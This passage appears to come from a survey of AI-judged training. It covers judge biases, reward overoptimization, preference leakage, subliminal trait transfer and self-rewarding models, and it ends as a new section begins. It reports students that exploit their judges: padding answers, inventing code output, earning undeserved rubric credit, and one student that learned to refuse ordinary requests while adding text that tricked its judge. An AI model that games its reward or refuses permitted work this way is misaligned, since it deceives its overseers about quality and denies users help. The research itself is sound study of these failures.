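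None of these newer experiments repeats the original design, in which the same strong model writes all the answers in one condition and judges answers in the other. Their students have at most about eight billion parameters. For models of that size, the finding that feedback adds nothing once the teacher is as strong as the judge seems overstated. But a gain over a student that copied people or a weaker model still does not show that judging was the best use of the stronger model.

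## How a fixed judge's errors reach the student and the test

Most of the experiments so far used a model as a judge to label the training pairs, grade the trained student, or both. The harm from a judge's mistakes depends less on their number than on whether they follow a pattern the student can learn.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a judge compares pairs in which one answer is clearly better, and flips 20 per cent of its labels at random. The flips do not depend on anything in the answers, so the student cannot learn to exploit them, and over many pairs they largely cancel out. Now suppose a second judge always chooses the longer answer, which is the better one in 80 per cent of the pairs. Both judges are right equally often, but all of the second judge's mistakes favour longer answers. More labels make this preference easier to learn, so the student learns to pad its answers.

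Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of faulty judges and checkers and give a formula for the random case. Let $r^*$ be the reward a perfect checker would give (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one) and $\tilde r$ the reward the student receives. If the checker accepts wrong answers at rate $\rho^+$ and rejects correct ones at rate $\rho^-$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\,r^*$$

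If the judge rejects 20 per cent of correct answers and accepts 20 per cent of wrong ones, correct answers receive an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.2. The gap between them is 0.6, down from 1 with a perfect judge, which mostly slows learning. When both error rates reach 50 per cent the gap disappears, and above that training favours wrong answers.

Experiments mostly support this. In one study in the survey, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters improved from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent on a mathematics test with the rewards reversed for 40 per cent of the training questions. With correct rewards it reached 75.9 per cent. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30 per cent of the rewards were reversed, so the formula does not always hold. Reward models also tolerate random errors. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), accuracy on one benchmark was 0.80 when a quarter of the training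 labels were arbitrary and 0.76 when half were.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested systematic errors by training models on arithmetic with a deliberately corrupted checker. Moderate random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final result. When the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stopped at 64.3 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent for a correct checker. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent. Students rewarded for "Certainly" opened with it and then mostly did the sum properly, but those rewarded for "python" wrote code and made up its output.

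The difference depends on how good answers with the rewarded feature usually are. If they are better than average, rewarding the feature tends to stall progress, but if they are worse than average and already common, it can destroy the skill. Egashira and colleagues also had the checker accept wrong answers close to the correct one. Accepting near misses on only one side of the correct answer did more damage than accepting them on both sides, although the one-sided checker made fewer errors at the start. A judge's error rate before training is therefore a poor guide to the harm it will do. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) likewise shows that judge errors of equal size can harm the trained model to very different degrees.

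Small biases matter too, because training amplifies them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers a bias in human raters that moves the probability of preferring one answer from 0.50 to 0.53. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is a reward difference of 0.12. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the best student under the KL-penalised objective has odds of writing the favoured answer over the other that are about 3.3 times what they were before training. If the bias recurs across many prompts, a preference too small to notice in a single label can become obvious in the student.

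### What judges get wrong

The best-known bias is towards an answer's position. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, Qian (2026) had GLM-5.3-Flash compare each of 382 pairs of short Chinese essays twice, in opposite orders. The two verdicts agreed for 79.5 to 83.3 per cent of the pairs, depending on the round. For the rest, about one pair in five, the verdict changed because of the order or chance. The figures do not show how much was chance, because the two comparisons were separate runs.

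Judges often favour long answers, which is why AlpacaEval 2 has a score corrected for length, but they can also favour short ones. When Qian's judge was consistent, it chose the shorter essay in 68 per cent of pairs. Qian then used the judge's labels to train a small model with DPO on prompts that asked for about 300 characters, and the median answer fell from 237 characters to 75. When the training data was restricted to pairs that differed by at most 30 characters, the median still fell to 121, apparently because the judge favoured colloquial writing, which tends to be short. Balancing the lengths in a dataset is therefore not enough to remove the bias.

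Judges also tend to prefer their own text. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared two public rankings: AlpacaEval 2.0, which GPT-4 Preview judged, and LMArena, which uses human votes. GPT-4 Preview ranked one place higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, but a one-place difference for one model is weak evidence of the size of the effect.

Rubrics create errors of their own. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) collected 53,447 cases in which a judge ruled that an answer met a criterion and three stronger models all disagreed. In 36 per cent of these cases the answer met only part of the criterion, in 35 per cent the judge gave credit for something the answer had not stated, and in the rest it accepted related content in place of what the criterion required. A weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as a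 strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions.

Some judges approve answers with no content. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3-70B approved single symbols and stock opening phrases 80.6 per cent of the time on average, GPT-4o 14.6 per cent and OpenAI's o1 6.0 per cent. Larger judges were not reliably harder to fool.

### Overoptimization

A judge's bias can help a student at first and then harm it. Suppose longer answers are more useful up to 300 words and less useful beyond that, but the judge scores longer answers higher at any length. A student that starts with 100-word answers learns to write longer ones, and both its score and its answers improve. Because the judge still rewards length past 300 words, the student's answers keep getting longer, and its score rises while their quality falls. A KL penalty limits how far the student moves from its starting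 behavior, but a developer who sees only the score cannot tell where the limit should be.

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a "gold-standard" model as a substitute for true quality. They fitted a reward model to its preference labels, trained a student on the reward model, and tracked how both models scored the student's outputs. The reward model's score kept rising after the gold-standard score had begun to fall.

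Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the design with language models as judges. (This is not the Liu, Shi and Sun group that wrote the survey of human feedback.) Their gold standard was OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict those scores, then used the judges to train three other models.

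Most students trained with judges that scored without reasoning first eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their gold-standard scores fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak before it, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it. The 14-billion-parameter judge scored 87.8 for agreement with the gold standard on a fixed test, where 100 is perfect, but its students still overoptimized.

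Other judges reasoned in writing before they scored, and their students' gold-standard scores rose throughout. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that one student, based on Llama 3.1 8B, had learned to refuse ordinary requests and add text that led the judge to accept the refusal as correct. A second judge can reveal overoptimization only if it does not share the first one's weaknesses, and the trick worked on the gold-standard model even after the researchers rewrote that model's instructions to guard against it. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1 in Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, where the student scored 89.6 per cent on creative writing and Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2.

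Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel from three companies instead: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B scoring its answers against rubrics. Every 25 steps they looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and measured the share that all three panel members rejected:

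| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39 to 65% | rose from 63 to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15 to 21%, no upward trend | 19 to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the student seemed by the end to be learning mostly how to obtain undeserved credit. Its score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score rose until training ended.

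The strong judge could not make up for a bad rubric, though. When strong models compared answers without any rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4 per cent of prompts. The rubrics mostly listed things an answer should contain, and the student's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise.

Students do not find every weakness in a judge. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gupta and Joshi planted eight known biases in a rubric judge to see which ones students would exploit. Students exploited six, the first after 68 training steps and the last after 478. They took longest to exploit the biases least related to the task.

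### Why a fixed judge can become less accurate

A judge can also become less accurate without being exploited, because the student's answers change while the judge stays the same. This problem, called judge drift, can happen when developers fit or tune a judge on answers from an early student or from other models, since the current student's answers may look quite different. Gupta and Joshi cite a reward model for reasoning steps that lost accuracy as reinforcement learning went on.

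Another cause is that good answers are harder to tell apart. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge picks the better of two answers only 55 per cent of the time when their rewards differ by 0.2. If a student improves until most of its answers are about equally good, the labels become nearly random, even though the judge is no worse than before.

The mistakes that remain may also be subtler. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then judge the answers without seeing the solutions. Judges were much worse at rejecting wrong answers when a stronger model had written them. In one case that Gupta and Joshi quote, the share of wrong answers rejected fell from 68 to 17 per cent. Judges also rejected 49 per cent of correct answers to the hardest questions, compared with 0.6 per cent for the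 easiest.

Zhou and colleagues compared different models, not one student at different stages of training, so their results are indirect evidence of drift. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, the strong judge did not become more likely to give undeserved credit, perhaps because its student was so much smaller. Drift is most likely when a student catches up with its judge, and is a main reason to retrain the judge on the student's current answers.

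### Preference leakage

Errors also reach the test when the model that grades it is related to the one that supplied the training data. Li and colleagues call this preference leakage. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of two pretrained students on each model's answers. Then they compared the students in pairs, using the same three models as judges.

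The leakage score measures how far a judge favours its own student. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60 per cent and Gemini gives the same student 40, the average is 50, and GPT-4o's figure is 20 per cent above it. The score is the mean of this excess for the two judges, each rating its own student. It averaged 23.6 per cent over two benchmarks for Mistral 7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini, but was close to zero for students of GPT-4o and Llama. There may have been no bias in the second case, or GPT-4o and Llama could have similar preferences, since a shared bias would not affect the score.

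The researchers then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the data, and how the student learned from it:

| Condition | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model writes the data and judges | 23.6% |
| Data from a model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3 to 22.3% |
| Judge from the same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Judge from an older series of the same family | 2.8% |
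| Same model as judge, DPO on its preference labels | 5.2% |
| Same model as judge, its answers used as in-context demonstrations | −2.7% |

Copying therefore caused far more leakage than training on preference labels did. Sharma and colleagues found that students that copied GPT-4 did as well as those trained on its feedback, but GPT-4 graded both groups and probably favoured the copies more. Leakage could explain some of the apparent strength of copying, although Li and colleagues tested different models, so their figures cannot simply be subtracted from the earlier results.

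The bias seems to come largely from style. Judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier correctly identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4 per cent of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the bias score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent. The bias was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and largest on subjective ones.

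The safest evaluations use human raters, or questions whose answers a program can check. If a model has to grade, it should come from a different family from every teacher and judge used in training. That is hard to guarantee, because companies seldom disclose whose text their models learned from. A panel of models from several families reduces the risk. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel included an OpenAI model, and both of their training judges also came from OpenAI. But they counted a credit as undeserved only if every panel member rejected it, so any bias towards the training judges would have made the problem look smaller. Qian's design is weaker, because GLM-5.3-Flash both labelled the training pairs and graded the final model.

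### Traits carried by unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. In a typical experiment, a teacher model is told to love owls and writes sequences of random three-digit numbers. A student model trained on those numbers becomes more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. Filtering out mentions of owls would not prevent this, because the data contains none.

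The effect is strongest when teacher and student share a base model, but even then it is unreliable. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports meaningful transfer by this method in only one of four models tested.

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, asked whether a judge could pass on a trait without writing any of the data. The judge and the student were both copies of Qwen 2.5 7B. The student, which had no special instruction, wrote five number sequences for each prompt. The researchers calculated how much more probable each sequence became when they instructed the judge to love a certain animal. They labelled the sequence with the largest increase as chosen and the one with the smallest as rejected, then trained the student with DPO.

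The student's preference for cats rose by 5.5 on the paper's scale, compared with 6.5 for a student trained on numbers written by a cat-loving teacher. Reversing the labels lowered the preference by 7.9. The effect was weakest for pandas, and a second round of training strengthened the effect in some cases. Each label carries only one bit of information, but 30,000 labels that are slightly biased in the same direction can shift a model, and nobody could see this systematic error by reading the pairs.

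The experiment differs from ordinary AI feedback in that the researchers computed the labels from the judge's probabilities instead of having it read two answers and choose one. They have only preliminary results for judges that give a verdict in words. The student and judge were also the same model.

Preference data can sometimes pass on hidden traits without a shared base. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues that scores the pairs in an existing preference dataset by how well they fit a hidden instruction and keeps the highest-scoring ones. The selected pairs look unrelated to the instruction, but training on them with DPO produces the behaviour it describes, even in students built on a different model. Using a judge from another family is therefore a sensible but incomplete precaution against hidden traits.

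### The case for AI judges

The usual alternative to an AI judge is a human, who also makes errors. AI feedback is much cheaper than human feedback, as Lee and colleagues estimated and Srivastava and Aggarwal (2026) note in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*. A developer can also test an AI judge on known cases and rerun it with a better prompt. In Qian's pilot, the AI judge correctly identified whether a human or an AI had written 22 of 24 texts (92 per cent), whereas the best human score on the same material was 75 per cent.

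Good judges also agree with people quite well. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 for accuracy against human graders, which is within the range of agreement between people. Li and colleagues cite a rank correlation of 96.7 per cent between Arena-Hard, which a model judges, and human votes on LMArena. But a correlation across many models can be high even if the judge is unfair to a few of them, and agreement on existing answers does not show how well a judge will work once a student trains against it.

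### Remedies and their measured effects

Showing each pair in both orders deals with position bias but means discarding some data. Qian did this and kept only the 307 of 382 pairs on which the two verdicts agreed. The method doesn't address other biases, and the preference for short essays was still present in the remaining pairs. It helped to add to the DPO loss a small SFT term, which also rewards the student for reproducing the chosen answer. The median length recovered from 75 to 156 characters, and the judge still preferred the new model to the original in 77 per cent of 24 comparisons, with ties counted as half.

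Using several judges helps less than their number suggests, because different models often make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges were only about as useful as two independent ones. More sophisticated ways of combining their votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap to nine independent judges. Another study had more success with a method that allows for shared errors. Neither study tested its methods in training.

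Giving a judge better instructions has mixed results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes six rounds of work on a judge of code quality, tested on 54 collections of code that experts had graded. Several rounds of stricter definitions and extra checks achieved little. In the last round, the judge had to write its reasons before its score, and its exact agreement with the experts rose by 9.3 points, to 51.9 per cent. In Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiments, rubrics raised an untrained judge's agreement with the gold standard from 41.7 to 60.9, but students trained with a rubric-guided judge still overoptimized.

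Li and colleagues tested several remedies for leakage on pairs that people had already judged. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured related models than wrongly rejected them. A warning in the prompt barely changed this gap, from 17.8 points to 18.3. Having GPT-4 reason before judging reduced it to 15.6, and adjusting the scores using a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3.

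Developers can also train a judge to resist known tricks. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, this cut the average number of wrongly accepted answers during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that such answers had caused. A new search still found tricks that worked on the improved judges 9 to 31 per cent of the time.

A developer who cannot make a judge reliable can still try to stop training in time. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for this that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the student's prompt, have the student write answers, and measure how much less probable those answers are when the rubric is removed. This gap narrows as the student learns to meet the rubric. In all four runs, it was narrowest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. The weak judge's own scores did not show when to stop, because they kept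 rising until the end of training or close to it.

A further step is to send the hard cases to people, but the evidence for this is indirect. In a study of models training on their own majority answers, which Gupta and Joshi include, supplying correct labels for 20 per cent of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty checker with a correct one at some steps. Doing this at one step in ten was enough to overcome most plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required the correct checker at every second step. Even then, the students usually kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct answers.

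## Models that judge and train themselves

A student model can improve even when its judge is the model it started from, as happened in one of Lee and colleagues' experiments. The usual explanation is that a model can recognise a good answer more reliably than it can produce one.

### The generation–verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this explanation into something they could measure. A generator $f$ writes answers and a verifier $g$, which may be the same model, scores them. Let $J(f)$ be the true average quality of the generator's answers, such as the share that are correct. The verifier's scores $\hat u_g$ determine the weight $w$ that each answer receives, and $f[w(\hat u_g)]$ is the mix of answers after this reweighting. The generation–verification gap is the resulting change in quality:

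$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40 per cent of the time. When it checks its own answers, it accepts 80 per cent of the correct ones and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers it keeps 32 correct and 18 wrong, so 64 per cent of the kept answers are correct, and the gap is the 24-point rise from 40 per cent. If it accepted 80 per cent of both kinds, the gap would be zero. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest gain possible. Here it is 24 out of 60, or 0.4.

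One study sampled 128 answers per question from pretrained models of the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, had each model score its own answers, and filtered out those with low scores. On mathematics questions, filtering did not improve accuracy for the smallest models or Llama 2 7B with nearly every scoring method. It did help medium and large models when they reasoned in writing before scoring. When models scored answers out of ten, the gain in accuracy relative to the model's original error rate rose steadily with pretraining compute. The absolute gain did not, because a model that is usually right has fewer mistakes to filter out.

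The task mattered as much as the size of the model. These are the results, in per cent and percentage points, for three Qwen2 models:

| Parameters | Trivia: accuracy | Trivia: gap | Sudoku: accuracy | Sudoku: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.87 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| 7 billion | 29.09 | 0.79 | 2.09 | −0.07 |
| 72 billion | 41.45 | 0.28 | 8.82 | 16.99 |

A model that does not know a fact is unlikely to notice that its answer is wrong, so filtering its trivia answers achieves almost nothing. On sudoku, only the largest models benefited from filtering, even though checking a finished grid is much easier than filling one in. Song and colleagues suspect that most models saw plenty of checked mathematics in pretraining but few checked sudoku grids. A task that is easy to check in principle may therefore still be hard for a particular model to check.

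The gap also fell almost to zero within two or three rounds when the researchers repeatedly trained Qwen1.5 models on their own filtered answers to school mathematics questions. It fell at about the same rate for models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. Part of the early improvement came from better formatting rather than better mathematics. After one round, the two smaller models scored higher than the filtered answers they had trained on because they had learned to put the answer in the format the test required.

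### Sharpening

A model cannot gain new information by training on its own answers. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, start from this point and propose that self-training instead makes existing knowledge easier to reach. They define sharpening as any process that moves a model's probability towards the answers that the model itself scores highly.

In the version they analyse, the score is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole answer. This score can help the model find answers it would otherwise miss, even though it comes from the model itself. A model writes one token at a time, and choosing the most likely token at each step does not always produce the most likely complete answer. Searching for that answer can be impractical, but computing the probability of an answer already written is easy.

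If the developer uses this score as the reward in the KL-penalised objective, the best student has the form

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before training. Suppose it gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and $\beta$ is 1. Training squares these numbers and rescales them to add up to one, so the first answer rises to 0.66 and the second falls to 0.24. Another round, starting from the new model, takes them to 0.87 and 0.11. If the first answer is correct, the model has improved a great deal. If the second is correct, the same training has made the model worse.

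Sharpening also requires the favoured answer to appear among the model's samples. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient, the average of 1/p, where p is the probability of the model's most likely answer. They prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to this coefficient. If the most likely answer has a probability of one in a thousand, a few dozen samples will usually miss it. Reinforcement learning that explores unusual answers can need less coverage, but only under further assumptions about the models.

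In tests with seven models and six tasks, sampling 50 answers and keeping the one with the highest probability often beat taking the most likely token at each step. Fine-tuning on answers chosen this way also improved performance in the cases tested. For one small model, Phi-3.5 Mini, correct answers to mathematics problems tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones, which sharpening requires.

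### Self-rewarding models

In January 2024, Yuan, Pang and colleagues published the best-known self-training loop in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 answers that people had written and 1,630 examples of judging. To make the judging examples, they had a model score answers that people had already ranked, and kept its judgements only where the scores agreed with the human ranking.

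In each round after that, a separate fixed model wrote new prompts, and the student wrote four answers to each. The student scored every answer three times, out of five, against a short rubric, and the researchers averaged the scores. They paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, discarded ties, and trained the student on the pairs with DPO. The new version wrote and judged the answers for the next round.

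The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 was 9.94 per cent before self-training, 15.38 per cent after one round and 20.44 per cent after two. Its judging also improved, with agreement with human rankings rising from 78.7 per cent of pairs before self-training to 81.7 per cent after two rounds. This gain was much smaller than the earlier one from human-derived judging examples, which had raised agreement from 65.1 to 78.7 per cent.

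The judge changes in this loop because it is also the model being trained. Yuan and colleagues' main experiments did not include a run in which the original version kept judging, so it is unclear how much the changing judge contributed. They also used another company's model, Claude 2, to decide when to stop training in each round, so the loop was not entirely closed.

The win rates may also overstate the improvement, because the average answer grew in length from 1,092 to 2,552 and GPT-4, the grader, tends to favour long answers. A human comparison on 50 prompts agreed with GPT-4, but the researchers did the rating themselves, although they did not know which model had written each answer. Gains were small in mathematics and reasoning, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.27 to 57.70 per cent during self-training. Yuan and colleagues expected the improvement to level off, but they stopped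 after two rounds of self-training and did not find out where.

### Training the model to judge

Self-rewarding improves a model's judging only as a side effect of training it to answer. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds direct training for the judge. The same model writes answers, scores them, and compares its own judgements in a third role called the meta-judge.

The researchers began with Llama 3 8B Instruct and fine-tuned it on Yuan and colleagues' judging examples. In each round, the model wrote seven answers per prompt and judged each answer eleven times. For every prompt, the researchers took the answer whose scores varied most and had the meta-judge compare pairs of judgements of that answer. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer the best judgement over the worst, alongside the usual training on pairs of answers. To stop answers getting longer, they paired the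 shortest high-scoring answer, as the preferred one, with the longest low-scoring answer.

They also ran self-rewarding with the same control on length but no direct training for the judge. These are the win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length:

| Method | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | 25.47 | 26.93 | 30.38 | 34.87 | 35.49 |
| Meta-rewarding | 25.47 | 27.85 | 32.66 | 35.45 | 39.44 |

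Most of the improvement came from ordinary self-rewarding. Meta-rewarding was only 0.58 points ahead after three rounds, and most of its final lead of about four points appeared in the fourth, although the researchers trained the judge only in the first two. Better judging could have had a delayed effect, but a single run of each method is not enough to establish that. On Arena-Hard, meta-rewarding finished at 29.1 per cent and self-rewarding at 27.3 per cent, with overlapping margins of error.

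The evidence that the judge improved is also weak. On 170 pairs, the original Llama model agreed with GPT-4's labels 55.95 per cent of the time and the final meta-rewarded model 57.44 per cent, a difference of two or three pairs. Agreement with human rankings rose at first but did not keep rising.

The meta-judge developed a strong bias towards higher scores. Before training, it preferred the judgement with the higher score in 63 per cent of comparisons that had a winner, and after one round this rose to 98 per cent. The judge learned to give higher scores, raising its average from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of five, which left little room to tell good answers apart. Nothing in the loop could correct this, because the meta-judge had the same weights as the judge. Some later methods train answering and scoring together in one model but take the scoring data from elsewhere.

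### Self-play against fixed answers

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) does without a judge. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, take a dataset of prompts with good answers and have the model write its own answer to each prompt. The answer from the dataset is always the chosen one and the model's own is always the rejected one. The loss has the same form as DPO's:

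$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{t}(y\mid x)} - \lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{t}(y'\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $y$ is the answer from the dataset, $y'$ is the answer written by the previous version $\pi_t$, and $\lambda$ has the same role as $\beta$. After each round, the new model replaces $\pi_t$ and writes the rejected answers for the next round. The model stops improving once its answers are indistinguishable from those in the dataset, so the dataset limits what it can learn.

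The target answers in Chen and colleagues' experiments came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues produced with OpenAI's models, although they describe target answers as human. In practice, SPIN trained the student to copy a stronger model more thoroughly. The student, a version of Mistral 7B, had already been fine-tuned on the same collection, and further SFT on those dialogues added less than one point to its average score on six benchmarks. SPIN raised that average from 58.14 to 63.16 in four rounds. The first round added 2.66 points, the second 1.32, and the last two about one point combined.

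This improves on plain copying, but it is not evidence that a model can improve without a teacher. MACPO's developers later compared their method, in which weak teachers and a strong student learn from each other, with self-training.

### When repeated self-training makes a model worse

Repeatedly training a model on its own output can also damage it, an effect called model collapse. Part of the cause is that a finite sample can miss rare answers. Suppose a model gives an unusual but correct answer 1 per cent of the time, and its next version trains on 100 of its answers. The chance that none of the 100 is the unusual answer is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent. A model that copied such a sample perfectly would never give that answer, so training on its own output could not bring it back. Over many rounds, rare answers disappear and common mistakes become more common.

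Keeping real data in the training set helps because it restores what the samples have lost. In 2024 Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models deteriorated when each round's synthetic data replaced the earlier data, but not when it was added to the original real data. SPIN has a similar safeguard because it reuses the same target answers in every round.

Another way to prevent collapse is to check the synthetic data and train only on what passes. Song and colleagues cite research in which this worked with a reliable verifier. A model checking its own work gives weaker protection. In their repeated training runs, the model became more likely to produce at least one correct answer in a few attempts at a question, but less likely to do so in many attempts. The likely reason is that the model could not recognise some of its rare correct answers, so the filter removed them.

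An outside check can work without covering everything. In the majority-answer study that Gupta and Joshi include, checking a well-chosen fifth of the problems was enough.

### Self-distillation from critiques

In much of the work from 2026, a model learns from itself but receives extra information from elsewhere. In self-distillation, the same model acts as student and teacher with different prompts. The student sees only the question. The teacher also sees some helpful context $c$, such as a correct solution or the result of running the student's code, and the student trains to match the teacher's probabilities. For a token $a_t$ that the student has written, the training signal is

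$$A_t = \log \pi(a_t \mid x, c, a_{<t}) - \log \pi(a_t \mid x, a_{<t})$$

where $a_{<t}$ stands for the earlier tokens of the answer. The signal is positive if the context makes the token more likely and negative if it makes it less likely.

Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, tested which context works best. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 282 hard mathematics problems in three ways. The first used reinforcement learning with a binary reward for a correct final answer. The second used self-distillation with a reference solution as the context. The third used self-distillation with a critique that followed the student's own steps, repeating the correct ones and replacing the first wrong one.

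| Training signal | Average accuracy | Accuracy of the majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| Binary reward | 19.72% | 26.67% |
| Reference solution | 30.56% | 43.33% |
| Step-by-step critique | 35.83% | 56.67% |

The critique beat the binary reward by 16.11 points and the reference solution by 5.27. A correct reference solution may still differ from the student's answer in wording and method, so the teacher lowers the probability of tokens throughout the answer, including those in correct steps. The critique concentrates the correction near the error. The teacher tended to repeat a mistake when the critic quoted the wrong step before correcting it, and drifted towards other ways of writing a correct step when the critic merely said it was correct.

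These figures come from only 30 test problems, so the 13-point lead in majority answers over the reference solution is a difference of four problems. Kara and Ersoy also picked the best checkpoint separately for each method and measure, which inflates all the scores. At the end of training, the self-distilled models scored about 8 points higher than those trained with the binary reward.

More importantly, the critique came from QwQ-32B, a frozen 32-billion-parameter model with the reference solution in its prompt, and not from the student. The result shows that a model can make good use of detailed outside criticism, but not that it can criticise itself. The transfer is also still one-way, because neither the critic nor the teacher changed during training.

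### Consistency without correctness

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a more ambitious case for training a model against itself. They argue that many faults are visible only when several answers are compared. A model that agrees with whatever opinion the user expresses may give a plausible answer each time, and the problem becomes clear only when two users with opposite opinions ask the same question. They propose a function $\phi$ that scores how consistent a set of answers is, and training that increases

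$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x_{1:n}, y_{1:n})\big]$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is an ordinary training objective, $x_{1:n}$ and $y_{1:n}$ are related prompts and the model's answers to them, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of consistency. They treat self-judged RLAIF as a special case, in which the model's answers should be consistent with its own assessments of them. Here the critic really is the model itself.

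Pres and colleagues mainly argue that spotting an inconsistency is easier than writing consistent answers, an example of the generation–verification gap. But a model could become consistent by giving the same wrong answer every time, or by answering so cautiously that it never contradicts itself. They accept this, and recommend combining consistency training with ordinary training or limiting how far the model can move from its starting point. They also cite a 2026 finding by Africa and Mani that consistency training can make flattery worse in models that researchers built to study such faults.

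Theory has not removed the difficulty. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse repeated training in which the reward is the model's own log-probability. They count a round as a failure on a prompt if the new model gives its favourite answer a probability of one half or less. For a hard enough problem, the failure rate after one round is at least of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

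where $n$ is the number of samples, $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could produce, and $\kappa_0$ is Huang and colleagues' coverage coefficient for the starting model. A model that begins with little confidence in any answer therefore needs many samples. Over repeated rounds the influence of this poor start shrinks exponentially, provided that the model's confidence never falls too low and its favourite answer stays clearly ahead of the others.

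This explains how a model can come to put most of its probability on one answer, but the definition of success does not require that answer to be correct. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, one round raises the probability of the first answer to 0.66, which counts as a success even if the second answer was the correct one.

Whether self-training helps depends on how often a model's confidence or judgement agrees with the truth, which cannot be determined from the model's own scores. Song and colleagues suggest using a small set of questions with known answers to adjust how much weight the model's judgements receive, even if those judgements tend to be wrong. This works where people or programs can supply the answers. When the model already does a task better than anyone available to check it, the developer has to rely on a weaker supervisor.

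## Weak models as supervisors of stronger ones

In many experiments, a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels becomes more accurate than the weaker model. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation. The strong model would be no better than its supervisor if it learned to reproduce the labels exactly.

### Why a student can exceed its supervisor

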